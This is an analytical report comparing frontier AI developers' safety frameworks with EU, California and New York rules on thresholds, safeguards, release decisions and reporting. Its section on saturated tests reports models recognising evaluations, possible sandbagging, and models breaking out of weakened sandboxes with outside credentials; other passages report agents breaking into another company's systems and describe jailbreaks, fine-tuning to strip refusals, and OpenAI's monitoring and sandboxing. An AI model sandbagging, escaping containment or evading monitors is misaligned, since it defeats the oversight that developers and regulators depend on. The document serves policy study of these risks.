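2. The doubling is plausibly due in large part to automation, and not to more staff or more computing power, so that a continuation of the trend would probably bring still faster progress.

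Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much compute and a threefold gain in efficiency, for a combined 9-fold scale-up. At twice the rate, one year would bring an 81-fold scale-up (9 × 9). Anthropic (2026) added this clarification in April because readers could have taken the earlier wording to mean doubling researchers' productivity, which is a much lower threshold.

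The policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, and Anthropic deals with SB 53's definition in separate compliance documents.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for each risk it tracks. A model is "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit how many attacks people can carry out, for example by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and execute a novel attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

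Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the first critical capability level for cyberattacks when it gives attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at a severe scale. Of the three thresholds, this is the closest to a statement of risk, because expected harm depends on how many attackers there are and what damage they do, as well as on the model. It is also the hardest to test. OpenAI's testers can at least check whether a model breaks into a simulated network, but Google DeepMind also has to infer from such a result how much harm the model would add in the real world.

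### From a test result to a finding

None of the three companies relies on a score alone. OpenAI first runs automated tests with indicative cut-offs, then studies the model more closely where needed. An internal Safety Advisory Group then reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders. When the evidence is unclear, OpenAI sometimes assumes the higher risk. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent as High for biological and chemical risk as a precaution, though it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

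Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its critical levels to get a warning before a model reaches those levels. Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the cyber alert threshold in 2025, and the company concluded that the model had not reached the critical level but that a successor might within months.

Anthropic does not fix its evaluations in advance because, according to its policy, AI is developing too quickly to specify in great detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. Its staff instead write an argument based on test results and other evidence, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. This lets Anthropic use the best evidence available at the time, but it loses some of the benefit that CSET saw in criteria fixed beforehand, because the people weighing the evidence already know which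 conclusion it supports.

In 2026, this procedure became harder to apply to the threshold for automated research. In February, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the version of the threshold then in force, but said that ruling it out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult" and took assessments "more subjective than we would like". The company released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic judged that the model was well below its human researchers and that its effect on the pace of research was in line with current trends.

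METR, a non-profit evaluator, had meanwhile begun an 11-week study inside Anthropic. It estimated that benchmark scores for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8 (quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). The threshold of 2 lies inside that interval, so the benchmark data alone could not show whether Anthropic had met it.

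The answer also depended on which models METR counted. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, while someone looking only at released models could argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from one jump. People outside the company would have had data only on the released models.

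METR was fairly sure that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI but called the figure uncertain, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. The Indian Express reports that staff using the most capable internal model estimated it made them about 12 times as productive. Even if the true figure is half that, research output per person rose far more than the rate of progress did, which supports Anthropic's decision to separate the two in its definition.

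METR published its findings on 5 November, after Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns that much of the redacted material had several plausible readings. A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models had been low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, went further in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, writing that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed already.

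Anthropic issued two findings that seem to conflict. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, the company said it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in an amended prospectus for investors, it announced that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) argues that both can be true, because the card concerns a single model while the prospectus concerns the direction of the company's research.

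He is right about the wording. The policy lets Anthropic base the finding on what it expects as well as what it observes, and the acceleration test applies to a rate of progress, which is not a property of any single model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, was less forgiving and accused the company of gaslighting its readers about the risk from automated research. I think the fair complaint is narrower, that anyone who read only the system card would have missed the more important half of the answer.

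### Risk tolerance and paired indicators

A capability threshold describes what a model can do, but risk also depends on who would misuse the model and how well the safeguards work. A risk tolerance accounts for all of these. It is the highest level of overall risk that a developer will accept, ideally stated as a probability and a severity, such as one attack of a given size in a given number of years. Anthropic's policy contains no such figure. The company instead describes the remaining risk in words and explains whether the benefits justify it.

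Siméon Campos and colleagues proposed a way to link risk tolerance to testing in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which borrows from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The developer first states its risk tolerance, then derives pairs of measurements from it. One measurement in each pair is a risk indicator, which tracks how dangerous the model is, such as its score on a hacking test. The other is a safeguard indicator, which tracks how well the developer controls that danger, such as the share of malicious requests it blocks. Once the risk indicator reaches a set level, the safeguard indicator must reach a corresponding level, chosen to keep the remaining risk within the tolerance.

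An invented example shows the arithmetic. Criminals make 200 attempts a year to shut down a city's water supply, and each has a 0.1% chance of success. Cedar's tests suggest that its model would raise that chance to 0.3%. Cedar will tolerate 0.25 expected successes a year, or one every four years. Attackers whom its safeguards turn away keep their original 0.1% chance, so the expected number of successes is:

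attempts × (share denied × 0.1% + share not denied × 0.3%)

| Share of attempts denied the model's help | Attempts with help | Expected successes a year | Within 0.25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 0.60 | No |
| 80% | 40 | 0.28 | No |
| 87.5% | 25 | 0.25 | Just |
| 90% | 20 | 0.24 | Yes |
| 95% | 10 | 0.22 | Yes |

Cedar's paired rule is therefore that a model which triples an attacker's chances needs safeguards that deny help to at least 87.5% of attempts. At 90%, the model passes by only 0.01. If criminals find a trick after release that cuts the rate to 80%, Cedar is over its limit. The same happens if the safeguards hold but the model actually raises the chance of success to 0.4%, which gives 0.26. To leave room for such errors, a developer could require an estimate of at most 0.22, which would need safeguards that deny help to 95% of attempts. That rate could then fall to 90% without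 breaching the tolerance.

Of the 0.24 expected successes, 0.20 would happen even if Cedar's model did not exist. Whoever sets a tolerance therefore has to specify whether it limits the total risk or only the risk the model adds. The example also assumes that attackers whom Cedar turns away find no help elsewhere. If a rival's unprotected model is just as good, they will use that instead, and Cedar's safeguards will not change the total. Anthropic cites a version of this problem as its reason for no longer promising to keep its own risks acceptable regardless of what competitors do.

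The obvious objection is that nobody knows these numbers. Catastrophic attacks are too rare for past cases to give reliable rates, attackers change their methods, and a more helpful model may tempt more people to try. A developer under pressure to release could also choose estimates that let its model pass. In the example, safeguards that stop 80% of attempts fail if Cedar estimates that the model raises the chance of success to 0.3%, but pass if it estimates 0.2%. Anthropic has had a milder version of this problem. An early version of its policy required tests with a sixfold safety buffer, but in a 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic admitted that its techniques could not give confident predictions of that kind.

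Defenders of risk estimates reply that a company that releases a model has already accepted some level of risk, whether or not it writes that level down, and that written assumptions at least let critics challenge them. Engineers have also estimated the chance of rare disasters before. In 1975 the US Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, using the failure rates of individual parts because there were hardly any meltdowns to count. A review three years later supported the basic method but found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty.

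That record supports using estimates, but not trusting a result that passes the threshold by only 0.01. Some conclusions also hold even when the inputs are wrong. Raising the denial rate from 80% to 90% halves the risk that Cedar's model adds, whatever the number of attackers or their chances of success, because half as many of them get help. Cedar could defend that comparison far more confidently than its total of 0.24.

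### Saturated tests and models that recognise a test

All of these methods depend on evaluations that can still distinguish dangerous models from safe ones. Early evaluations mostly ruled danger out by showing that a model failed at simple parts of a task and so could hardly manage the whole. Once nearly every strong model passes those parts, the test is saturated, and a high score no longer shows how far a model is from the threshold.

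Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a cyber test in which Anthropic gave its models 1,829 published software vulnerabilities to rediscover. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. Only about 190 remain for a better model to find, so the test can measure little further improvement. Rediscovering known flaws is also weak evidence that a model can break into a defended network. Biology results are similarly hard to interpret. Anthropic concluded "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

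Developers can write harder tests, but a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. It might behave better than usual, or it might hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. The Code requires signatories to minimise the risk of such deception during evaluations, and it lists a model's ability to detect that it is being evaluated among the possible sources of systemic risk.

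According to Help Net Security, Anthropic's latest models, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 (the version with stricter safeguards), voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being evaluated. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict.

The company had also run more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain the model. Most of the tasks were impossible to solve without breaking out. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The rate may have fallen because training improved or because the models had learned to recognize the test. Opus 5.5 offers some evidence for better training, since its output mentioned a possible test less often and it still broke out in only 3.3% of scenarios. That evidence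 is limited, because a model can detect signs of a test without mentioning them.

Anthropic also checks its test results against monitoring during training, transcripts of internal use, outside testing and research into the model's inner workings. Even so, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes and may have stronger hidden abilities. In September, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures that its models had misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

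## Safeguards and the decision to use or release a model

The EU's Code of Practice bars signatories from going ahead with a model while its risk is unacceptable. California's SB 53 has no such rule, and neither does New York's RAISE Act in the form that takes effect in January 2027. Both states require a large frontier developer to describe how it applies safeguards and reviews them before release, and then to follow that description. New York's legislature passed a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, but amendments removed it in 2026.

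### Safeguards against misuse and misbehaviour

Under Commitment 5 of the European Commission's safety chapter, a signatory's safeguards must be appropriate for the risk and robust against people who try to break them. Attackers may jailbreak a model by wording a request so that it answers something it should refuse. They may also fine-tune it, since a little further training can remove its tendency to refuse. The chapter leaves the choice of safeguards to the developer but gives examples, including filtering dangerous material out of the training data, training the model to refuse, screening what users ask and what the model answers, and giving vetted customers access before everyone else.

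Which safeguards will work depends on how the developer releases the model, and the chapter requires signatories to take that into account. If Cedar, the invented developer, runs its model on its own servers, it can screen every request and cut off a customer who misuses the model. If Cedar publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without the screening, and Cedar cannot recall the copies. Only the safeguards built into the model would remain, and users could try to remove those with further training.

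The chapter requires safeguards to reduce risk to a level the developer has defined as acceptable. It sets no minimum standard for their performance, such as a share of attacks they must stop, so a developer with a looser definition needs less protection. The developer must justify its definition in its framework, which the AI Office can read without redactions.

A model that a developer trains or uses in-house needs different safeguards, because the danger may come from the model's own actions. OpenAI rebuilt its protections in the summer of 2026, after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company now runs model-written code in stronger sandboxes and has added network controls, designed so that one compromised program doesn't open a path to the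 internet. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or fragment of a word) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators.

If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages OpenAI's safety, security and research staff. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI requires this monitoring whenever it runs reinforcement learning or evaluations that involve tools on its stronger models. It had not previously monitored all such work. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

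### Security for the model weights

Screening and monitoring do not help once a thief has copied the model's weights. Commitment 6 therefore requires each signatory to set a "Security Goal" naming the attackers the signatory intends to resist. These must include insiders and outside groups that do not work for a state. The chapter's glossary defines such an outside group as roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The group already has major infrastructure for cyberattacks but starts with no access to the target.

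This describes a well-organised criminal gang and is close to the third of five attacker classes in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report that the chapter cites as guidance. RAND's two higher classes cover the operations of leading state agencies. The chapter does not name states, but signatories must add any other attackers they expect, given their models' current and future capabilities. If governments would want to steal a developer's model, the developer could hardly justify a goal of stopping only criminal gangs.

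An appendix lists what this means in practice. Cedar would have to:

- keep a register of every device and location that holds the weights;
- encrypt them, and decrypt them only into temporary memory for legitimate use;
- check at least every six months which people and programs have access;
- run background checks on staff who could reach them;
- keep the model itself in a sandbox, because the chapter's definition of an insider includes an AI model that tries to copy its own weights out;
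- test its defences with simulated attacks.

Cedar may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and it may phase the measures in as the model becomes more capable. It needs none of them for a model less capable than one whose weights are publicly available, because a thief could download the better model instead.

SB 53 covers the same subject in one line, which requires a framework to describe the developer's practices for protecting unreleased weights from modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders, according to the text in AGORA. The statute doesn't specify which attackers those practices must stop or what measures they must include. Cedar could publish a plan that would stop a careless employee but not the ten-person gang and still comply, as long as it carried out the plan.

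### Responsibility inside the company

Commitment 8 of the Code concerns who manages risk within the company. Signatories must assign responsibilities at every level, and the European Commission sets out a division of labour that it presumes to be sufficient:

- A committee of the board, or a comparable independent body, oversees how the company manages risk.
- The executives who run research and products are responsible for the risks that their own work creates.
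- Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors the process and carries out risk assessments. This person must not also run research or products.
- A head of internal audit, or someone in a similar role, gives the board assurance that the process works.

The separation in the third role matters most when a company is deciding whether to release a model. If Cedar's head of products also judged whether the product was safe, they would lose a bonus by finding a problem. Companies must also give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. Smaller companies may use simpler arrangements.

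Signatories must also promote a "healthy risk culture." The chapter's examples include staff feeling comfortable raising concerns, as reported in anonymous surveys, and no retaliation against anyone who takes well-founded concerns to the authorities. But the chapter doesn't give the chief risk officer a veto. If Cedar's chief executive wants to release a model against the officer's advice, the officer can take the matter to the board committee, which may or may not act.

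SB 53 requires a framework to describe the "internal governance practices" that ensure the company carries out its processes, but it does not require a separate risk officer or board committee.

### The rule on going ahead

Under Measure 4.2 of the Code, signatories may develop a model, place it on the market or use it only if they have determined that the risks are acceptable. If a risk is unacceptable, or they can reasonably foresee that it soon will be, they must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before proceeding. Where necessary, they must also keep the model off the market, restrict who can use it, or withdraw it if it is already there.

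A signatory's framework must also state whether outsiders, including governments, have any influence on the decision and, if so, through what process. The chapter does not require signatories to give outsiders any influence.

California requires a developer only to describe its mitigations and how it reviews them before it deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) writes that the framework must explain why the company believes its measures are adequate. This slightly overstates the statute, which does not require the developer to defend the result of its review.

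SB 53 does not forbid the release of a model, whatever the review finds. The closest it comes is a legislative finding that safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks, but such findings create no duty.

A company can still bind itself. If Cedar commits in its framework not to release a model until certain safeguards pass their tests, an earlier release would violate its legal duty to comply with the framework. But if Cedar writes only that it "will consider" a delay, it can do so and then release the model without delay, which gives its lawyers a good reason to prefer this wording.

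### New York's release ban

New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the bill as the legislature passed it that June, set a firmer rule. No large developer could deploy a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The bill also required large developers to put appropriate safeguards in place before deployment. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damages, caused by a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by serious criminal conduct by a model acting without meaningful human intervention.

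The ban also covered a developer's own use of a model, because the bill defined "deploy" to include it, with exceptions for training, developing and evaluating models. A company could therefore have broken the law by using a dangerous model internally for other tasks, even if it never released the model. The Attorney General could have sought an injunction ordering a company to stop. The bill did not define "unreasonable", so the courts would have had to decide how much risk was too much.

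In Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, DLA Piper lawyer Michael Atleson called these duties "fundamentally different" from transparency rules, which only require companies to describe risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments removing the ban on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeals the entire earlier article and replaces it with one that contains neither the ban nor the separate duty to implement safeguards. The new article also omits the Attorney General's express power to seek an injunction. It instead uses California's list of subjects for a framework, with one change of wording. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in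 detail" how it "handles" each. That may help the Attorney General object to a vague framework, but it does not help against a detailed one with low standards.

New York still prohibits large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a current disclosure statement and paid their share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers matters such as the developer's owners and addresses, and the penalty for operating without one is $1,000 a day. The regulator can make rules to implement the Act and may consider further reporting requirements, but these powers would be a weak basis for bringing back the release ban.

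### How OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic decide

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the most explicit promise to stop development. A model that reaches the High level needs suitable security during development and safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before deployment. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI will halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

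The word "specified" is better read as requiring that the safeguards also be working before training resumes, because the framework elsewhere requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development. Read alone, the word would let training resume once OpenAI had written down what the safeguards should be. By OpenAI's definition, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. That threshold is far higher than California's, so safeguards could satisfy OpenAI's test and still leave a risk that California calls catastrophic.

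OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that this version had stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. An online critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, approved of the direction of the misuse safeguards but found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, but it cannot block a release because the company's leadership can approve or reject its advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees leadership's decisions. Under the company's framework, the board can reverse those decisions, including a decision to release a model, but it does not have to approve each release in advance.

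The framework also allows OpenAI to "adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protections, according to *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025). To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

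The last condition is a weak limit. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of dangerous requests and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 60%. OpenAI could drop to 65% and still be more protective than the rival. Most of the constraint therefore has to come from the condition on overall risk. The drop adds little harm if the people OpenAI stops would have gone to the rival anyway. But some attackers might not know about the rival's model, and others might get more from having both.

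California may not be able to hold OpenAI to all of this. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026) to explain how its practices meet SB 53 and the Code. There it called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, including practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". SB 53 may not require OpenAI to keep promises that appear only in the Preparedness Framework, though the ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk could still apply. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework to bring together its safeguards for training and deployment.

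Google DeepMind makes a narrower promise in its Frontier Safety Framework, which ties the decision to use or release a model to a safety case, a structured argument that the company has reduced the risk to a manageable level. Since September 2025, the company has promised to review a safety case before any external launch of a model that has reached a relevant critical capability level. For models that can do advanced AI research, the promise also covers large-scale internal use. Google DeepMind (2025) describes "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" as part of its assessments. In April 2026, it added "tracked capability levels" in some domains.

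The February 2025 version of that framework left decisions to internal councils and said that a response to a warning "may" include pausing deployment or development. It also said that the company's adoption of its protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This condition was broader than OpenAI's clause because it did not require a rival to have released anything and set no minimum level of protection.

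At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The 2024 version of the company's policy required them to share a decision to deploy with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the directors, before going ahead, but neither had to approve it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, and since then it has not promised to hold back if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

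Anthropic's condition is harder for outsiders to check than OpenAI's, which requires OpenAI to point to a particular model that a rival has released. Anthropic has to judge its own position in a race in which the leading companies keep their best models private for months.

### A dangerous model before its safeguards are ready

Suppose Cedar is still training its next model. In a test, Cedar's staff give the model a single instruction, to stop the pumps at a simulated, heavily defended water company. The model works out a new kind of attack and carries it out without help. This puts it in Cedar's highest cyber tier and would meet OpenAI's definition of Critical. Simple jailbreaks still get past Cedar's screening, and its security could not resist the ten-person gang. The sales team has promised the model to customers next month.

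| Text that applies | What Cedar has to do next |
|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Stop developing, releasing or using the model until new safeguards and a fresh assessment show that the risk is acceptable |
| California's SB 53 | Follow its own framework; release is lawful if the framework allows it and Cedar publishes its transparency report |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same as in California, with a current disclosure statement on file |
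| OpenAI's framework | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security that meet the Critical standard |
| Google DeepMind's framework | If the model has reached the critical level for cyberattacks, complete and review a safety case before any external launch |
| Anthropic's policy | Nothing because of cyber ability alone, since the policy has no threshold for it |

The Code does not strictly treat every model in the highest tier as unacceptable, but Cedar would find it hard to justify calling this one acceptable, because its framework has to set out the safeguards needed at each tier and Cedar does not have them. Cedar would also have to define a new tier above the one the model has reached. It might be able to continue some work, such as letting a small team test the model in a sealed environment, if it could show that the risk from that use was acceptable.

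If Cedar had not signed the Code, Article 55 would still require it to mitigate the risk, but it would have to persuade the Commission that its own method was adequate. Under the release ban that New York repealed, the Attorney General could have argued that selling the model next month created an unreasonable risk, regardless of the terms of Cedar's framework.

The outcome also depends on the test results. If Cedar's model had automated a known type of attack on a reasonably well-defended target, it would have reached only High under OpenAI's framework. Cedar could then have continued training with stronger security. It would have needed safeguards against misuse before releasing the model, and safeguards against misbehaviour by the model before using it at large scale in-house.

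Under Anthropic's policy, the model could still meet the threshold for sabotage if people relied on it heavily and it had access to sensitive assets. Anthropic could also restrict a model with dangerous hacking abilities for reasons outside the policy, but a company that copied only the policy's text would have no duty to do so.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It then paused part of its training while it strengthened its controls.

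### Who should decide

People who want to leave the decision to developers point first to developers' expertise. A developer's staff can study a model for months before anyone else sees it, compare versions with and without safeguards, and change a filter the day they discover a jailbreak. The technology also changes faster than legislation. In August 2026, OpenAI described monitoring that was a response to an attack by its own agents the month before, and no statute drafted in 2024 would have specified it.

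This argument works better against detailed technical rules than against outside judgement. New York's ban named no test or safeguard, so it could have applied to any model, however the technology had changed. An engineer's knowledge of a model also cannot settle how much risk other people should have to bear. Governments can hire experts too. The chairs and vice-chairs who led drafting of the European Commission's safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff and to pay well above normal government rates. They cited Britain's AI Security Institute, which had recruited specialists from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

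Because "unreasonable" is such an open standard, a developer might learn only in court that its decision was unlawful, and might hold back a useful model to avoid that risk. Companies in other industries face the same uncertainty under negligence law, but judges there have many past accidents to draw on.

The main argument against leaving the decision to developers is their conflict of interest. For example, criminals could use Cedar's earlier model to attack water companies. With safeguards that deny help to 80% of attempts, the model adds 0.08 expected successful attacks a year, and at 90% it adds 0.04. Suppose each successful attack does $1 billion of damage, better safeguards would take three months to build, and each month of delay costs Cedar $20 million in profit.

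| | Wait three months | Release now |
|---|---|---|
| Profit Cedar gives up | $60 million | None |
| Expected damage to others, per year on sale | $40 million | $80 million |

If the model stays on sale for two years, waiting saves other people $80 million in expected damage and costs Cedar $60 million. An owner who had to bear both sums would wait. Unless victims can make Cedar pay for the damage, it bears only the $60 million cost of waiting, so it has a financial incentive to release the model now.

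Defenders of the companies reply that a disaster would hurt Cedar too, through lawsuits, lost customers and staff who quit. The Code's separate risk officer and board committee are meant to bring these long-term harms to the company's attention. Companies also sometimes accept delays without a legal order. OpenAI reported that its new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

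These pressures matter, but they are limited because a company cannot lose more than it is worth, and a severe attack could do far more harm than that. Competition weakens these pressures further, because a company that delays a release may lose customers to one that does not. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have acknowledged the effect of competition by making some of their safety commitments depend on what their rivals do.

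Under New York's original bill, the developer, which knows its model better than the state does, would have decided first whether to release it. The Attorney General could then have asked a court to stop the developer, so no regulator would have had to test every model. But the bill did not require developers to send the state their test results before a release, so the Attorney General might have learned that a model was dangerous only once it was in use.

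## What must be reported to the public and to regulators

California officials learn about a new frontier model much as the public does, from a report the developer posts on its website by the day of release. The European AI Office gets a far longer document, most of which the public may never see. Developers must also report certain incidents. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, and California officials concluded that state law did not require a report.

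### What developers publish

When a large frontier developer materially changes the framework that SB 53 requires it to publish, it must post the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

Each new frontier model also needs a transparency report, as does a substantially modified version of an old one. According to the statute's text in AGORA, every frontier developer must give its web address, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Birch, the invented developer with $300 million in revenue, could fit all of this on one page. Cedar, which counts as large, must add summaries of:

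- its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model;
- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part;
- the other steps it took to follow its framework for this model.

Companies published documents like these before any law required them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google put out system cards or model cards that report how a model did on tests of dangerous abilities. Under SB 53, such a card can serve as the transparency report. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1 already goes beyond a summary, discussing at length the company's thresholds for biological weapons and automated research.

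The main change for these companies is that they can no longer publish late or skip a model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. If SB 53 had been in force and those models had passed 10^26 FLOP, both companies would have had to publish by the day of release, regardless of how the models compared with others on the market. One reason the legislature gave for the law was its finding that not all developers' reporting was "consistent and sufficient".

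Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* (2026) gives SB 53 two out of five for safety, partly because the law sets no standard for the tests developers report. Cedar could ask its model twenty questions about water systems, report that it got six right, and satisfy the duty to summarize its results. The ban on misleading statements would stop Cedar from calling that test thorough, though it exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances.

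Developers may redact what they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. If Cedar's model exploited a flaw in water pump controllers, Cedar could leave out the flaw and say it had removed technical details to protect public safety. Trade secrets are a broader ground for redaction, since a developer could argue that many of its testing methods have commercial value. SB 53 does not require Cedar to send the unredacted version to anyone, so an official who doubted a redaction would first have to obtain that version.

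The public gets less information under the EU's Code of Practice. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. They need not publish anything about a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Cedar has to publish in California anyway, but Alder, whose smaller model falls only under European law, might publish very little.

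### What regulators receive in confidence

Signatories of the Code send the AI Office their framework and a Safety and Security Model Report for each model. The European Commission's safety chapter sets the deadlines. Suppose Cedar has just signed the Code and notifies the Commission on 1 March that its next model, planned for release on 10 June, will pass the compute threshold. Cedar then has four weeks, until 29 March, to give its framework final internal approval. Within five business days of that approval, it must give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

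The Model Report is due by 10 June. Cedar can take up to 15 more business days, until 1 July, if it sends an interim report without delay and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The interim report must explain why Cedar judged the risks acceptable. The chapter doesn't require Cedar to wait between sending a report and releasing the model, so the AI Office may not read the report until customers are already using the model.

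| | SB 53 transparency report (large developers) | Model Report under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | The public | The AI Office |
| Test results | A summary | All results relevant to systemic risk, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation |
| Case for release | No separate item | A detailed justification, including safety margins and the conditions under which it would no longer hold |
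| Safeguards | No separate item | A description of each, including its limitations |
| Future plans | None | How the developer intends to improve the model over the next six months |
| Updates | A new report for a substantially modified model | When the justification weakens, and usually every six months for the most capable models |
| Redactions | For trade secrets, security, public safety or legal reasons | Only where national security law requires them |

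Voluntary system cards overlap with the Model Report on test results and safeguards, but they rarely describe a model's architecture or the developer's plans for improving it. The samples are probably the most useful addition. If Cedar ran 40 relevant evaluations, the AI Office would get at least 200 samples and could ask for more. An official could see whether the model had tried and failed, refused to answer, or appeared to underperform deliberately, any of which can produce the same low score.

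The AI Office can also demand information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Office sent its first binding requests on 29 August 2026, and one set covered security, independent evaluations and monitoring of models after release.

California requires only one routine confidential filing, in which large frontier developers send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models. They file every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and communicate in writing. The office's guide, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a portal for these summaries and for incident reports, which members of the public can also submit.

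The duty covers "any assessment", so if Cedar assessed nothing in a quarter, it would arguably have nothing to send. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn that if only an assessment triggers reporting and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, companies have a reason to skip them or do them less rigorously.

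The summaries also reach very few people. They are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. The statute expressly lets officials share incident and whistleblower reports with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but that provision doesn't mention the summaries on internal use. Arnold and Llerena criticize such limits because assessments of unreleased models may be the most likely source of information that matters for national security. Readers can still learn something about one risk from internal use, automated research, because Anthropic already discusses it in its public Risk Report.

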